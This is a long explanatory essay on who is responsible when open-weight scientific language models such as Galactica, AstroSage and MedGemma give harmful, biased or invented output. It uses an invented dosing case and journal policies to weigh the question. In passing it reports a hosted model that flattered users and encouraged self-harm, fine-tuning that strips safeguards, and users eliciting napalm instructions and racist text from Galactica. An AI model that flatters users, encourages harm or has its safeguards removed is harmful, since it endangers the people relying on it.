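# Who Is Responsible for Harmful, Biased or Unfaithful Output from Open-Weight Scientific Language Models

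## What open-weight scientific models are and how their output can do harm

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What the model has learned is stored in its weights (or parameters), billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Research groups and companies publish such models for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and other sciences, and researchers, software firms and hospitals use them to answer questions, summarise papers and read records. Some of the text these models produce is wrong, and some of those errors hurt people. Responsibility could lie with the person who typed the prompt, the people who published the weights, the firm or hospital that put the model to work, or several of them together.

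The question is harder for downloaded models than for hosted ones. A company that runs a model on its own machines, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can watch for misuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model with a better one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI published the weights of the other model, gpt-oss-120b, and people download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. OpenAI cannot see what they do with their copies, stop them or replace the files.

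Downloaded models are easier to investigate in one respect. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a downloaded version does not change, while companies change hosted models without always announcing it and eventually retire them. An investigator with the right weights can rerun the model that produced a disputed answer, though differences in software and hardware may still alter the result. Michaelov and colleagues call a model open-weight only if its makers supply the complete weights, a description of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input. The makers can keep the training data secret, so an outsider may be able to reproduce an error without being able to trace its source.

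### How a specialist model comes about

A group can train a scientific model from scratch. Meta trained Galactica on papers and reference works in 2022, and the Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on DNA sequences in 2025. Most groups cannot afford this, so they take a base model, a general model that someone else has trained, and fine-tune it, which means they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

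*AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how AstroSage-Llama-3.1-70B, an astronomy model with 70 billion parameters, was built. The team started with Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it on about 250,000 preprints, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and a number of textbooks, adding ordinary web text so that the model would keep its general command of language. They then trained it on questions and answers so that it would follow instructions. The chipmaker NVIDIA supplied the largest share of this material, and less than a third of the total concerned astronomy. Finally, the team blended the result with Meta's chat version of Llama in a ratio of 85 to 15. If AstroSage gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in Meta's original training, NVIDIA's examples, the astronomers' papers or the blending, and a user cannot tell which from the answer.

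Such a model can also be made on a small budget. Nguyen, Ting and colleagues (2023) made *AstroLLaMA*, an earlier astronomy model, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on the abstracts of some 300,000 papers with four graphics processors. A releaser may therefore be Google or a few academics with no support desk or lawyer.

As of December 2026, the most prominent specialist model is Google's MedGemma 2, which Google adapted from its general model Gemma 4. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced it on 3 December as a model for developers who build clinical tools. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two sizes, one for hospital servers and one that runs offline on a phone. The smaller one answers 82.3% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, up from 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción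 Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). The older versions, MedGemma 1 and 1.5, are still wherever developers have installed them.

AstroSage is still the specialist model that researchers test in astronomy. In September 2026, Lama, Das and colleagues tested a version dated 9 October 2025 on 204 olympiad problems (*Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, 2026). It earned a third of the available marks, compared with 26% for Meta's chat version of the Llama model it is built on and 71% for OpenAI's general GPT-5.5. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to pick a specialist model over the best hosted ones. A laboratory or hospital may still prefer a model that it can run on its own machines, so that its data stay on site.

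AstroBridge, a newer astronomy model adapted from the Chinese base model Qwen3.5-9B, takes in raw images, spectra and brightness measurements. *The Great Chat in the Sky* (2026) promises to publish its weights, but until they are published, AstroBridge is not an open-weight model. In chemistry, the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse released ether0 in 2025.

### Harmful, biased and unfaithful output

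Output is harmful if acting on it can lead to injury or serious misuse. For instance, a chemistry model might propose a synthesis that gives off a poisonous gas and leave out the warning.

Output is biased if it differs by group, region, language or subject without a scientific reason. AstroBridge is a harmless example. Its makers trained it on 563 supernovae of type Ia, 314 of type II and only 110 of type Ibc. In their test it classified 77% of 266 supernovae correctly, but its average success rate across the three classes was only 50%. A program that answered "Ia" every time would have scored 68%, because about two thirds of the test supernovae were of that type. A skin-disease model can go wrong in the same way if its makers trained it mostly on photographs of pale skin, and a good overall score will then hide the infections it misses in dark-skinned patients.

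Output is unfaithful if it misstates its source or the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues gave AstroLLaMA the opening sentences of a real abstract about the Magellanic Stream, a ribbon of gas trailing two small galaxies near our own, and had the model write the rest. The real paper reported 13 stars that belong to the stream. AstroLLaMA instead invented the discovery of a "Southeastern Stream", along with its distance of 32.2 kiloparsecs, an error margin and a velocity. Nguyen and colleagues judged this the best of three completions for its grasp of the subject, but also listed invented numbers among the model's faults. They attributed this fault to the training objective, which rewarded predicting the next word well and included no check on facts. Anyone who asks a model to finish an abstract is asking it to invent text, but the result can do harm when a reader mistakes the figures for measurements,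 which an error margin makes more likely.

Harmful, biased and unfaithful output can overlap. For example, a summary that misreports a drug dose is unfaithful to the record, and it is also harmful if someone might prescribe from it.

Responsibility also depends on how the output came about. Some people intend harm. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards, which enough further training can do. Someone who does this to a biology model and asks it for help with a toxin is plainly a wrongdoer, and the argument is about whether anyone else shares the blame. When a doctor or an astronomer uses a model for its proper purpose and gets a bad answer, everybody involved may have acted in good faith. Blame then depends on whether they took enough care in testing the model, warning users and checking the output.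 Some cases fall in between. A developer can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something innocent, and a user in a hurry can rely on a model for work that its makers advised against.

### From the base model to the person affected

Seven parties may be involved between the first training run and the injury. They differ in what they know and what they can do about it.

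| Party | What it knows | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer: trains the general model | The original training data and tests; usually nothing about later scientific uses | The contents of the base model and the conditions on its reuse |
| Releaser: publishes the specialist model | The scientific training data, the test results, the faults found so far | Whether to publish, what to disclose, later versions; no copy already downloaded |
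| Host: offers the files for download | Which accounts fetched which files | Access to the page and removal of files from it |
| Integrator: builds the model into a tool or product | The product's purpose and the prompts and checks around the model | Choice of version, further fine-tuning, testing, updates to customers |
| Deploying institution: puts the tool into use | Its own staff, patients and records, and the errors they report | Whether to adopt the tool, who may use it and for what, when to switch it off |
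| User: prompts the model and decides what to do with the output | The case at hand, and often the source document | The prompt, the checking, the decision to act |
| Affected person: bears the result | Their own history; often not that a model played any part | Very little before the event; a complaint or a claim after it |

In practice, the chain is often shorter because one party fills several roles. Google is both base-model developer and releaser of MedGemma. Jacaranda Health, by Faisal's account, fine-tuned MedGemma for a text-message service on maternal health in Tanzania, which makes it both integrator and deploying institution. *Cosmosage* (2025) reports that Tijmen de Haan, who led the work on AstroSage, also put a cosmology assistant online on an academic computing cloud. Bug reports go to AstroSage's page on Hugging Face, according to the announcement. As the releaser, de Haan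 can fix a fault or shut the model down on that service, but not in copies of AstroSage that other people run.

Teams that deploy an open-weight model may also lack information about its accuracy. Faisal notes that Google offers a compressed build of the small MedGemma 2 for offline phones but has published no accuracy scores for it, so a team that ships this build has to test it or release it without knowing how accurate it is.

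Releasers put some of what they know about a model in a model card, a document published with the model that states its origin, intended use, tests and limits. AstroMLab's *AstroSage 8B*, the card for a smaller counterpart of the 70-billion-parameter model, lists brainstorming, teaching and literature review among the intended uses. The limits it lists include possible hallucinations (fluent but invented statements), training mainly for use in English, and testing mostly on multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice tests may not show how well the model writes summaries.

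A licence is the legal permission to copy, change and use the weights, under any conditions the releaser sets. An acceptable use policy lists the uses that the releaser forbids. Gemma 4 comes under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions, whereas MedGemma 2 comes under Google's own health terms and a separate list of prohibited uses. To download the earlier MedGemma from Hugging Face, a user has to log in and accept terms like these. Google's *MedGemma model card* says that "requests are processed immediately", so apparently nobody checks who is asking or why. The Decoder reported in *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* that the terms for MedGemma 1.5 left responsibility for the output with the user.

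Responsibility in these disputes can be moral, professional or legal. Moral responsibility concerns blame, which depends on whether a person knew or should have known of a danger and could have acted on it but did not. Professional responsibility is what the standards of an occupation require of a doctor, engineer or scientist, and a medical board, employer or journal can enforce it. Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages, a fine or a ban. A research group might have no legal duty to a patient but still have a professional duty to publish a correction.

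### The dosing case

In an invented example, a university group publishes an oncology model on Hugging Face in January 2027. The group made it by fine-tuning an open 8-billion-parameter base model on cancer papers and treatment guidelines. On the model card, the group names research and teaching as the intended uses, reports good scores on multiple-choice exams and warns that the model can make mistakes. The group has never tested the model on patient records.

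A company downloads the weights and builds a tool that condenses a long hospital record into one page. It tests the tool on several hundred records, checking for missed diagnoses and clumsy wording, but not for doses that changed during treatment. A hospital buys the tool based on those tests and tells its doctors to check each summary against the record.

One of the hospital's patients is receiving docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug. The first round caused a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so the oncologist cut the dose from 75 to 60 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Both figures are in the record, but the summary includes only the 75. A second doctor, covering for the oncologist in a full clinic, reads only the summary and prescribes 75. The patient develops a severe infection, spends five weeks in hospital and leaves with lasting kidney damage.

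The hospital reports the error to the company, which reports it to the university. Within a month the group posts a corrected model, but by then other people have downloaded the faulty one several thousand times.

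## The view that the user is responsible

In the dosing case, the second doctor could have opened the full record and had instructions to do so, but prescribed 75 milligrams after reading only the summary. People who hold the user responsible consider those facts decisive. The university did not know the patient existed, and the company did not know the dose had changed. The doctor knew what the summary was for, could compare it with the record and could decline to act on it. A model's text injures nobody until a person publishes it or acts on it, so that person has the last and often the best chance to prevent the harm.

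### Foresight and free release

Releasers cannot plan for every use of a model. People use the same astronomy model to write quiz questions, draft code and summarise papers, and an error that is harmless in a brainstorming session can be serious in a published table. People don't usually blame the maker of a spreadsheet program for a user's incorrect budget. This comparison fits the developer of a general base model better than the releaser of a specialist one. Meta could not have foreseen every purpose for which others would adapt Llama 3.1, but a group that trains a model on cancer papers and treatment guidelines can guess that somebody will use it on the records of cancer patients, even if the model card names only research and teaching.

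Holding developers liable would also make it expensive to give models away. Suppose, with invented figures, that one download in 5,000 leads to a successful claim for $500,000 against the developer. Each download then carries an expected cost of $100. A company can add that to its price, but a university that releases its model for free can't recover it from users. Its lawyers would sensibly advise it to publish the paper without releasing the weights.

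Other researchers would lose something if it did. Nguyen and colleagues published AstroLLaMA's training data along with its weights, partly so that other astronomers could help correct its inaccuracies. In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) describe a way to fine-tune Llama and Qwen models for research conversations. They released the models, data and code under a permissive licence, citing the risk that advanced AI will widen the gap between well-funded institutions and the rest.

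Liability would discourage release more under some rules than others. The sum above assumes that the releaser pays for every injury, however careful it has been. If releasers had to pay only for injuries caused by carelessness, a careful group would mainly bear the cost of testing and documentation, which might still deter a few academics with no budget for either. The argument also concerns only damages, so a university that owes an injured patient no money may still have a duty to give its users an honest model card and correct errors promptly.

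### Warnings in model papers

Many who release models say at publication that users are responsible for the output. In their ethics statement, Nguyen and colleagues caution researchers who plan to build on AstroLLaMA that it can generate inaccurate data and measurements. They also leave the remedy to others, inviting "the adoption of alignment strategies in future work". Google goes further and makes MedGemma's users "solely responsible for Outputs" in its terms.

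Gaddipati and colleagues ask researchers to treat their models' output as an aid, not an authority, "with final responsibility resting with human researchers". They had reason to be careful, because when people with advanced degrees talked with three models in a blind test, they judged only 52% of the new model's responses to be free of hallucinations, compared with 40% for the Llama model it was built on.

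Gaddipati and colleagues apply the same rule to themselves. They used Anthropic's Claude to help with code and wording, and they accept full responsibility for every claim and citation in their paper. But "human researchers" also includes the people who build scientific models, so the phrase alone does not distinguish the user from the releaser.

A warning helps a user who can act on it. Someone who knows that AstroLLaMA invents measurements can look up each one. The university in the dosing case warned only that its model "can make mistakes", which gave the doctor no reason to check the dose first.

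### The rules of scientific publishing

Journals decided early that authors are responsible for AI-generated text in their papers. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, made authors "fully responsible" for their manuscripts, including any parts that an AI tool produced (COPE, 2023). It reasoned that a tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper, so the responsibility falls to the human authors. A month later, the editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals made authors solely responsible for content and told them to cite language models as software, according to *What is the Role of Large Language Models* (Fouesneau, Momcheva and colleagues, 2024).

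The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI. Authors must disclose their use of AI, and editors may treat concealment as misconduct. Authors also may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

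In May 2026, arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit model output without checking it. FlowingData (2026) reproduces the announcement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the model wrote. CERN Courier (2026) gives the examples of references to papers that do not exist and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. After the ban, arXiv requires some of these authors to submit only peer-reviewed work, and typically lifts this restriction after three such papers.

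Some journals are harsher. In October, the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* announced that it would retract published papers with fabricated references and refuse all work from all their authors for three to five years, or permanently. It may also inform their employers and funders, according to 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*. *The Lancet* rejects papers, even ones it initially accepted, for inappropriate invented references, its deputy editor Sabine Kleinert told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*.

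李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"), describe a case that fits the user view well. Two Israeli researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of catalogue numbers from PubMed, the medical literature database, into formatted references. They included the result unchecked in a commentary submitted to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Most of the dozen or more references did not exist, and the journal retracted the commentary in July 2026. The researchers could have caught the error within minutes by looking up the titles.

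Yet these rules hold people responsible for signing a paper rather than for using a model. arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible, including any who never saw the prompt, but makes an exception for collaborations of thousands, which it trusts to find and punish the member at fault. In a Hong Kong case that 李 and 梅 also describe, a journal retracted a paper on fertility that cited invented works. The corresponding author, a professor, stepped down as associate dean, and the university said it would deal with the first author, a doctoral student, under its disciplinary rules. The nearest equivalent in a hospital is the doctor who signs the prescription, regardless of who produced the summary.

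Journals also have power only over the people who submit to them. An editor can retract a paper but cannot make Microsoft fix Copilot or a university retest its model. The rules establish who is accountable to readers for a paper, but not whether the tool's maker was also careless.

Academics disagree about how severely to penalise authors. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, the economist Jim Miller says he thinks less of people who publish invented references, but compares the offence to speeding. Other academics attacked him fiercely for this. Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

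### Less credit, the same blame

A philosophical argument supports the journals. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, a 2023 paper by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, argues that a person must put in effort, show talent or make some sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result, but need only be reckless or negligent to deserve blame for a bad one. Using a language model removes much of the effort of writing and so reduces the credit, but it doesn't excuse carelessness, so the blame stays the same. For example, a student deserves little praise for handing in a chatbot's good essay, but as much blame as any other careless publisher for publishing a chatbot's libel.

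In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge this way. They analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who produced a blog post with a standard language model, with a model fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing, or without AI. Robin skimmed the post and put it online, and it did either good or harm. Participants then rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

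Compared with writing by hand, using the standard model reduced Robin's credit by 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China. A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. Using the personal model instead restored most of the lost credit in the United States and the United Kingdom. Blame hardly depended on which model Robin used. Only the Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personal model, by 5 points, and that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience of and attitudes to AI. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for using none.

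The experiment supports the user view less than it may seem to. Robin only skimmed the post, so every participant was judging a careless user. Participants also did not rate the company that made the model, and those who blamed Robin heavily might have blamed the company too.

The part of the asymmetry about credit carries over to specialist models, with one difference. Robin earned credit with a personal model because it drew on Robin's own past work. A specialist model draws on the work of the scientists who wrote the papers and the group that trained it, so an astronomer who downloads AstroSage has no similar claim to credit. The releaser does, and receives that credit through publications and citations.

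The principle about blame still holds, but it applies to more than users. If negligence is enough for blame, a group that publishes an oncology model without testing it on any patient records may be negligent too. A specialist label also affects how much care we can reasonably expect from a user. A doctor who trusts a general chatbot with a chemotherapy dose is plainly careless, but there are better grounds for trusting a tool built on an oncology model, tested by its seller and bought by the hospital. Even then, ignoring the instruction to check its output would still count against the doctor. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also gave some responsibility to institutions and developers. They wanted institutions to train their staff, and developers to stress the risk of errors and attach disclaimers to doubtful text.

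Fouesneau and colleagues noticed that the asymmetry discourages astronomers from disclosing their use of language models, because an author who admits to using one gets less credit and closer scrutiny. In their 2024 survey of 27 people at a German astronomy institute, 78% thought that papers should credit language models, but only 28% said that they always did so. Medical authors also hide their use of AI for fear of biased reviews, according to RheumNow. When users hide their use of a model, releasers don't learn of faults they need to correct, and investigators don't know which model to rerun.

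### Objections and replies

It seems unfair to blame users for errors they had no real chance of catching. Fouesneau and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a chatbot model now long out of date, about magnetohydrodynamics, the physics of electrically conducting fluids. They got the answer that the theory assumes a plasma whose particles do not collide, which is the opposite of the truth. A newcomer would have no reason to doubt this, though a specialist would see the mistake at once. Even experts can miss errors when they check. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked all the references, but a journal editor still found an invented one, as Topaz told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*.

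Defenders can reply that users need not catch every error, as long as they don't rely on what they cannot check. arXiv's penalty fits this reply because it applies to authors who fail to check, not to every mistake that survives. The reply is convincing for a scientist who is free to write without a model, but weaker for a doctor in a full clinic whose hospital has made the tool part of routine work. Users also see only their own outputs. The doctor might have noticed one wrong dose, but only someone who ran the model on hundreds of records with altered doses could have learned that it tends to keep the old figure.

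The people harmed are often not users. The patient in the dosing case never chose the model or accepted its terms. Neither did Sarah Richardson, a professor. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) recounts how she learned from the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* about an invented citation involving her own work. Such cases remove one argument for the user view, that people who accept a risk should bear the consequences. Users may still be responsible, as drivers owe care to pedestrians who never agreed to the traffic, but they may be unable to compensate the people they harm. One author whose paper a medical ethics journal retracted over invented references in May 2026 was an American high-school student, according to 李 and 梅. If a student's error injured somebody, holding the student responsible would provide little compensation.

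Assigning responsibility to users has also done little to prevent errors so far. COPE made authors fully responsible in February 2023. Topaz and colleagues later examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. The harsher penalties are too recent to show in these figures, and they may work better. On 28 November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline that invented references "may be a thing of the past". But papers can also describe real references falsely, and those errors take much longer to find.

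The most practical difficulty is the time that checking takes. In autumn 2025, Zabludoff, a professor at the University of Arizona, had seven graduate students use general models such as ChatGPT and Claude for original research. The models returned false citations, links or summaries about 20% of the time, so the students looked up sources by hand and read the relevant passages. Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* that only about half of the students thought the models had saved time. Newer models may do better, but a tool still saves time only if prompting and checking together take less time than doing the work unaided.

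Some tasks pass this test easily. A researcher who asks for ten project ideas can discard the bad ones in a minute, and a programmer can run a short plotting script to see whether it works. Summaries are harder to check. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to read a record and 2 to read the summary, checking the whole summary against the record takes about 22 minutes, which is longer than reading the record alone. A hospital that bought the tool to save time was therefore counting on its doctors to ignore its instruction to check the summaries.

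A defender of the user view can answer that doctors should check only the facts that could injure someone, such as doses and allergies, which might take three minutes. This is sensible advice and would have protected the patient. But it works as long as the dangerous errors are where doctors look, and a doctor between appointments cannot run the tests needed to find out where a model goes wrong.

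## The view that the releaser is responsible

The university in the dosing case chose the training papers and had as long as it liked before release to run the tests that the doctor had no time for. It then decided to call the model an oncology model and to post the weights, which it could never take back. People who hold releasers responsible argue that a group in that position should answer for the errors it could have foreseen. They can also blame the doctor, since both may have been careless.

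The best-known case is Galactica, a scientific language model that Meta released in November 2022. Meta closed the public demo after three days and left the weights online.

### The release of Galactica

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained Galactica from scratch on 106 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 48 million papers made up 83% of the text, and code and reference works made up most of the rest. Other large models of the time learned mainly from web pages, and the team wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work. Galactica often did better than those models on scientific tasks. In a test of equations, for example, it got 68.2% right, compared with 49% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The team also put special markers around every reference in the training text so that the model could suggest a source for a researcher's sentence.

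Taylor and colleagues disclosed several weaknesses. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods about health, law and other subjects, the largest version of their model chose the true answer only 26% of the time. OPT, a general model from Meta, scored 21%, but the team still called their own score low and concluded that clean training data had not solved the problem. They wrote that models like theirs needed a way to verify generated text before being used in production, and left that to future work.

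Galactica's developers also tested it for bias. One test measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in a pair, so an unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, GPT-3 67.2% and OPT 69.5%. On sexual orientation, however, Galactica scored 77.4%, slightly worse than GPT-3.

The launch on 15 November was less cautious. The team announced on Twitter that Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles, and invited people to try it and download the weights. Its website called it "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). In *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes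 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, promising that anyone who typed in a text would get a paper "with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

Scientists tried it on subjects they knew. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that it cited papers that did not exist, some under the names of real researchers. The psychologist Gary Marcus had it write an encyclopedia entry about him and judged 85% of the text false.

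Other people tried to get harmful output from Galactica. In *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, Greene (2022) describes getting it to generate research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, which it recommended as a source of "dietary silicon". It also gave Greene incorrect instructions for making napalm and an article on the benefits of being white.

Meta had tried to prevent offensive output by filtering words, and this caused a second complaint. Vice reported that the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", all of which are subjects of research. Blocking some fields of research is also a form of bias, and the filter still let through racist output, such as the text Greene got that called white people the only race with a history of civilisation.

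On 17 November Meta took the demo down. It thanked people for their feedback and said the models were still available to researchers. LeCun was less gracious: "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

### How Black, LeCun and Ng read the case

Black mainly objected that the output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Black expected authors to put such text into real papers, reviewers to struggle to detect it, and researchers to be cited for work they never wrote. Other papers would then copy the false citations. Black thought a warning on the website would not solve the problem, because nobody could take the text back once it was in circulation. The rise in invented references in biomedical papers since 2023 supports this prediction for language models in general, though nothing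 connects the rise to Galactica.

LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product, and that scientists would still have to think for themselves, as drivers do with a driving assistant. He also told Greene that it is the job of journalists and academics not to be fooled. A driver can see the road when the car drifts, but the reader of a summary sees the error only after opening the source, which weakens the comparison. Snoswell and Burgess, writing in The Conversation, asked Galactica to explain ideas from their own fields and found that it used the right terms but got the details wrong. They concluded that an explanatory tool is useless if only an expert can tell when it is wrong.

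LeCun also referred Greene to the paper's section on toxicity and bias. Galactica did better than general models on the tests reported there, but those tests covered paired sentences, multiple-choice questions and 20-token continuations. None covered whole articles written on request, which the website offered.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, took a position between the two in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Ng admired the research, disliked the abuse its authors received and praised them for withdrawing the demo quickly, but would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefit and harm before the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. Ng also suspected that distrust of Meta explained part of the anger, since Stability AI had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. Ng thought it reasonable to hold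 a company with Meta's resources and reach to a higher standard. One can therefore believe that Meta owed the public more testing without accepting Black's view that the model was dangerous.

### The developers' later accounts

A year later, the project's lead author, Ross Taylor, conceded much of Ng's point. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, Taylor said that the eight people who built Galactica were overstretched and released a "demo of a base model without checks". They wanted to learn what scientists would ask, so they put four disclaimers about hallucinations on the demo and assumed good faith. They knew what the criticisms might be, and Taylor wrote that "we should have known better".

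In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor gave Lambert more detail. The team had agreed with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build Galactica into it as a writing assistant that would supply citations on request. For the demo, they raised the model's temperature, a setting that makes it pick less likely words more often. This improved the prose but made the citations worse. Taylor did not say whether the team knew this at the time, but they could have found out by generating a few hundred references at two temperatures and looking them up.

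In the same interview, Taylor called the criticism overblown, described some of the users as malicious and doubted that a better model would have fared any better under Meta's name. Taylor also hinted at undisclosed reasons for the withdrawal. Even so, Taylor thought the team had probably taken far too much risk because it wanted to be first.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, put more weight on what the public expected. In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Pineau said that Galactica was a research project with a low-key release, and that people wrongly took it for a product that would write their papers. This account is hard to reconcile with LeCun's promise on launch day or with the Overleaf agreement. Pineau conceded, however, that Meta had misjudged expectations and published no guide to responsible use.

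### The argument from foreseeability

Galactica's critics rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it can be put as an argument with five premises:

1. The releaser knew that the model makes a certain kind of error, or could have found out at reasonable cost.
2. The releaser could expect people to use the model for work in which that error does harm.
3. The releaser could have reduced the danger before publication by testing the model, correcting it, claiming less for it or limiting access.
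4. The releaser published without doing so.
5. That kind of error then harmed someone.

The releaser therefore bears part of the responsibility for the harm. Its share depends on how obvious the danger was, how easy the precaution would have been to take and what everyone else did.

Meta's conduct fits the first four premises closely. The team had measured low truthfulness in Galactica, advertised it for writing scientific articles and skipped checks that its lead author later wished it had made. There is stronger evidence that the release was careless than that it caused harm. The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI's Scientific Paper Generator Reportedly Produced Inaccurate and Harmful Content* lists minority groups and Meta itself as the harmed parties, but identifies no one who was hurt by acting on a false article.

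In the dosing case the injury is certain, but what the university could foresee is in doubt. It could not have known about this patient, but under this argument it only had to foresee the kind of error. Oncologists routinely cut doses after a bad reaction, so anyone who builds a model for cancer medicine has reason to ask what it does with two doses in one record. The university's responsibility for how the model was used is less clear, because its model card named only research and teaching, whereas Meta invited the public to generate articles. That reduces the university's share of responsibility but doesn't eliminate it, since hospital use was still easy to guess.

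Releasers today can't plausibly claim never to have heard of the problem. In the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute describe language models as designed to be helpful and convincing, without any overriding guarantee of accuracy. A releaser may not know how often its own model fails and on which tasks, and it can find that out only by testing.

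Testing before release is more valuable when the weights are published, because nobody can recall them. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals use a model for 1,000 summaries a day and that one summary in 10,000 leads to an injury. If someone discovers the fault after 30 days, a company that hosts the model can fix it at once, and about 3 patients will have been injured. If the hospitals run their own copies and keep using them for a year, about 36 patients will be injured. Catching the fault before release would prevent twelve times as many injuries in the second case. A releaser of weights therefore has reason to test more than a company that hosts its model, even if the models are identical.

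### Warnings, deliberate misuse and limited means

Meta can point to its four disclaimers. A scientist who read them and still published an invented reference was careless, and a precise warning shifts some responsibility to the user. But Meta's disclaimers conflicted with its advertising. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* records that the linguist Emily Bender mocked the company for offering access to all of humanity's knowledge while warning that the model made things up. Only the user sees the warning, not the colleague or patient who later relies on the text. A warning also proves that the releaser foresaw the error, which is the first thing its critics have to show. Under European product law, a warning is not a substitute for a safe product.

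LeCun's complaint about misuse is a fair response to some of the examples. Someone who asks Galactica for an article praising crushed glass and gets one has not been deceived, and could have written it without the model. Greene answers that the danger is to readers, who don't know where the article came from, and that a machine can produce such articles faster than journalists can refute them. Meta also foresaw offensive prompts, since it filtered for them. Still, the person who makes a deliberate fake deserves most of the blame for it.

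The complaint does not apply to Black, Snoswell and Burgess, who asked honest questions about their own subjects. The blog AI Weirdness used both serious and silly questions. Galactica answered 28 when asked how many giraffes had flown on a lunar mission. When asked for the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser, which a physicist might want to know, it gave a figure about a billion times too high. AI Weirdness also defended the silly questions, arguing that people have to name what they are searching for, and that a research tool is bad if it returns results for that thing whether or not it exists.

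The foreseeability argument requires a releaser to test only the uses it advertises or can easily predict. Even a small university, which has a better excuse than Meta because it cannot test every use of its model, could do this with modest tests. Suppose the university had written 50 artificial patient records in which the dose changes halfway. If the model kept the old dose in 10% of such cases, the chance of seeing no error in 50 records would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If it did so in only 1% of cases, the chance would be about 61%. A few days' work would almost certainly have exposed a common fault but would probably have missed a rare one, and it would be unfair to blame the university for missing it.

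A group that lacks the resources for even this can still claim less for its model. A sentence on the model card stating that nobody had tested the model on patient records would have cost nothing, and might have led the company to test more carefully. Galactica's eight developers were overstretched too, but they worked for one of the world's richest companies, which decided how many people to assign to the project.

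Meta trained Galactica from scratch, so it could not blame anyone else's model. Most specialist models are built on a base model, and the tendency to keep an old dose might come from there. That would affect how blame is divided between the base-model developer and the releaser, especially if the developer knew of the fault and didn't disclose it. The releaser is still responsible for testing. The 50 records would have exposed the fault wherever it came from, and the university could have chosen another base model or decided not to publish. The releaser has a better excuse when only somebody with access to the original training data could have found the fault.

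### Whether a demo and a weight release carry different duties

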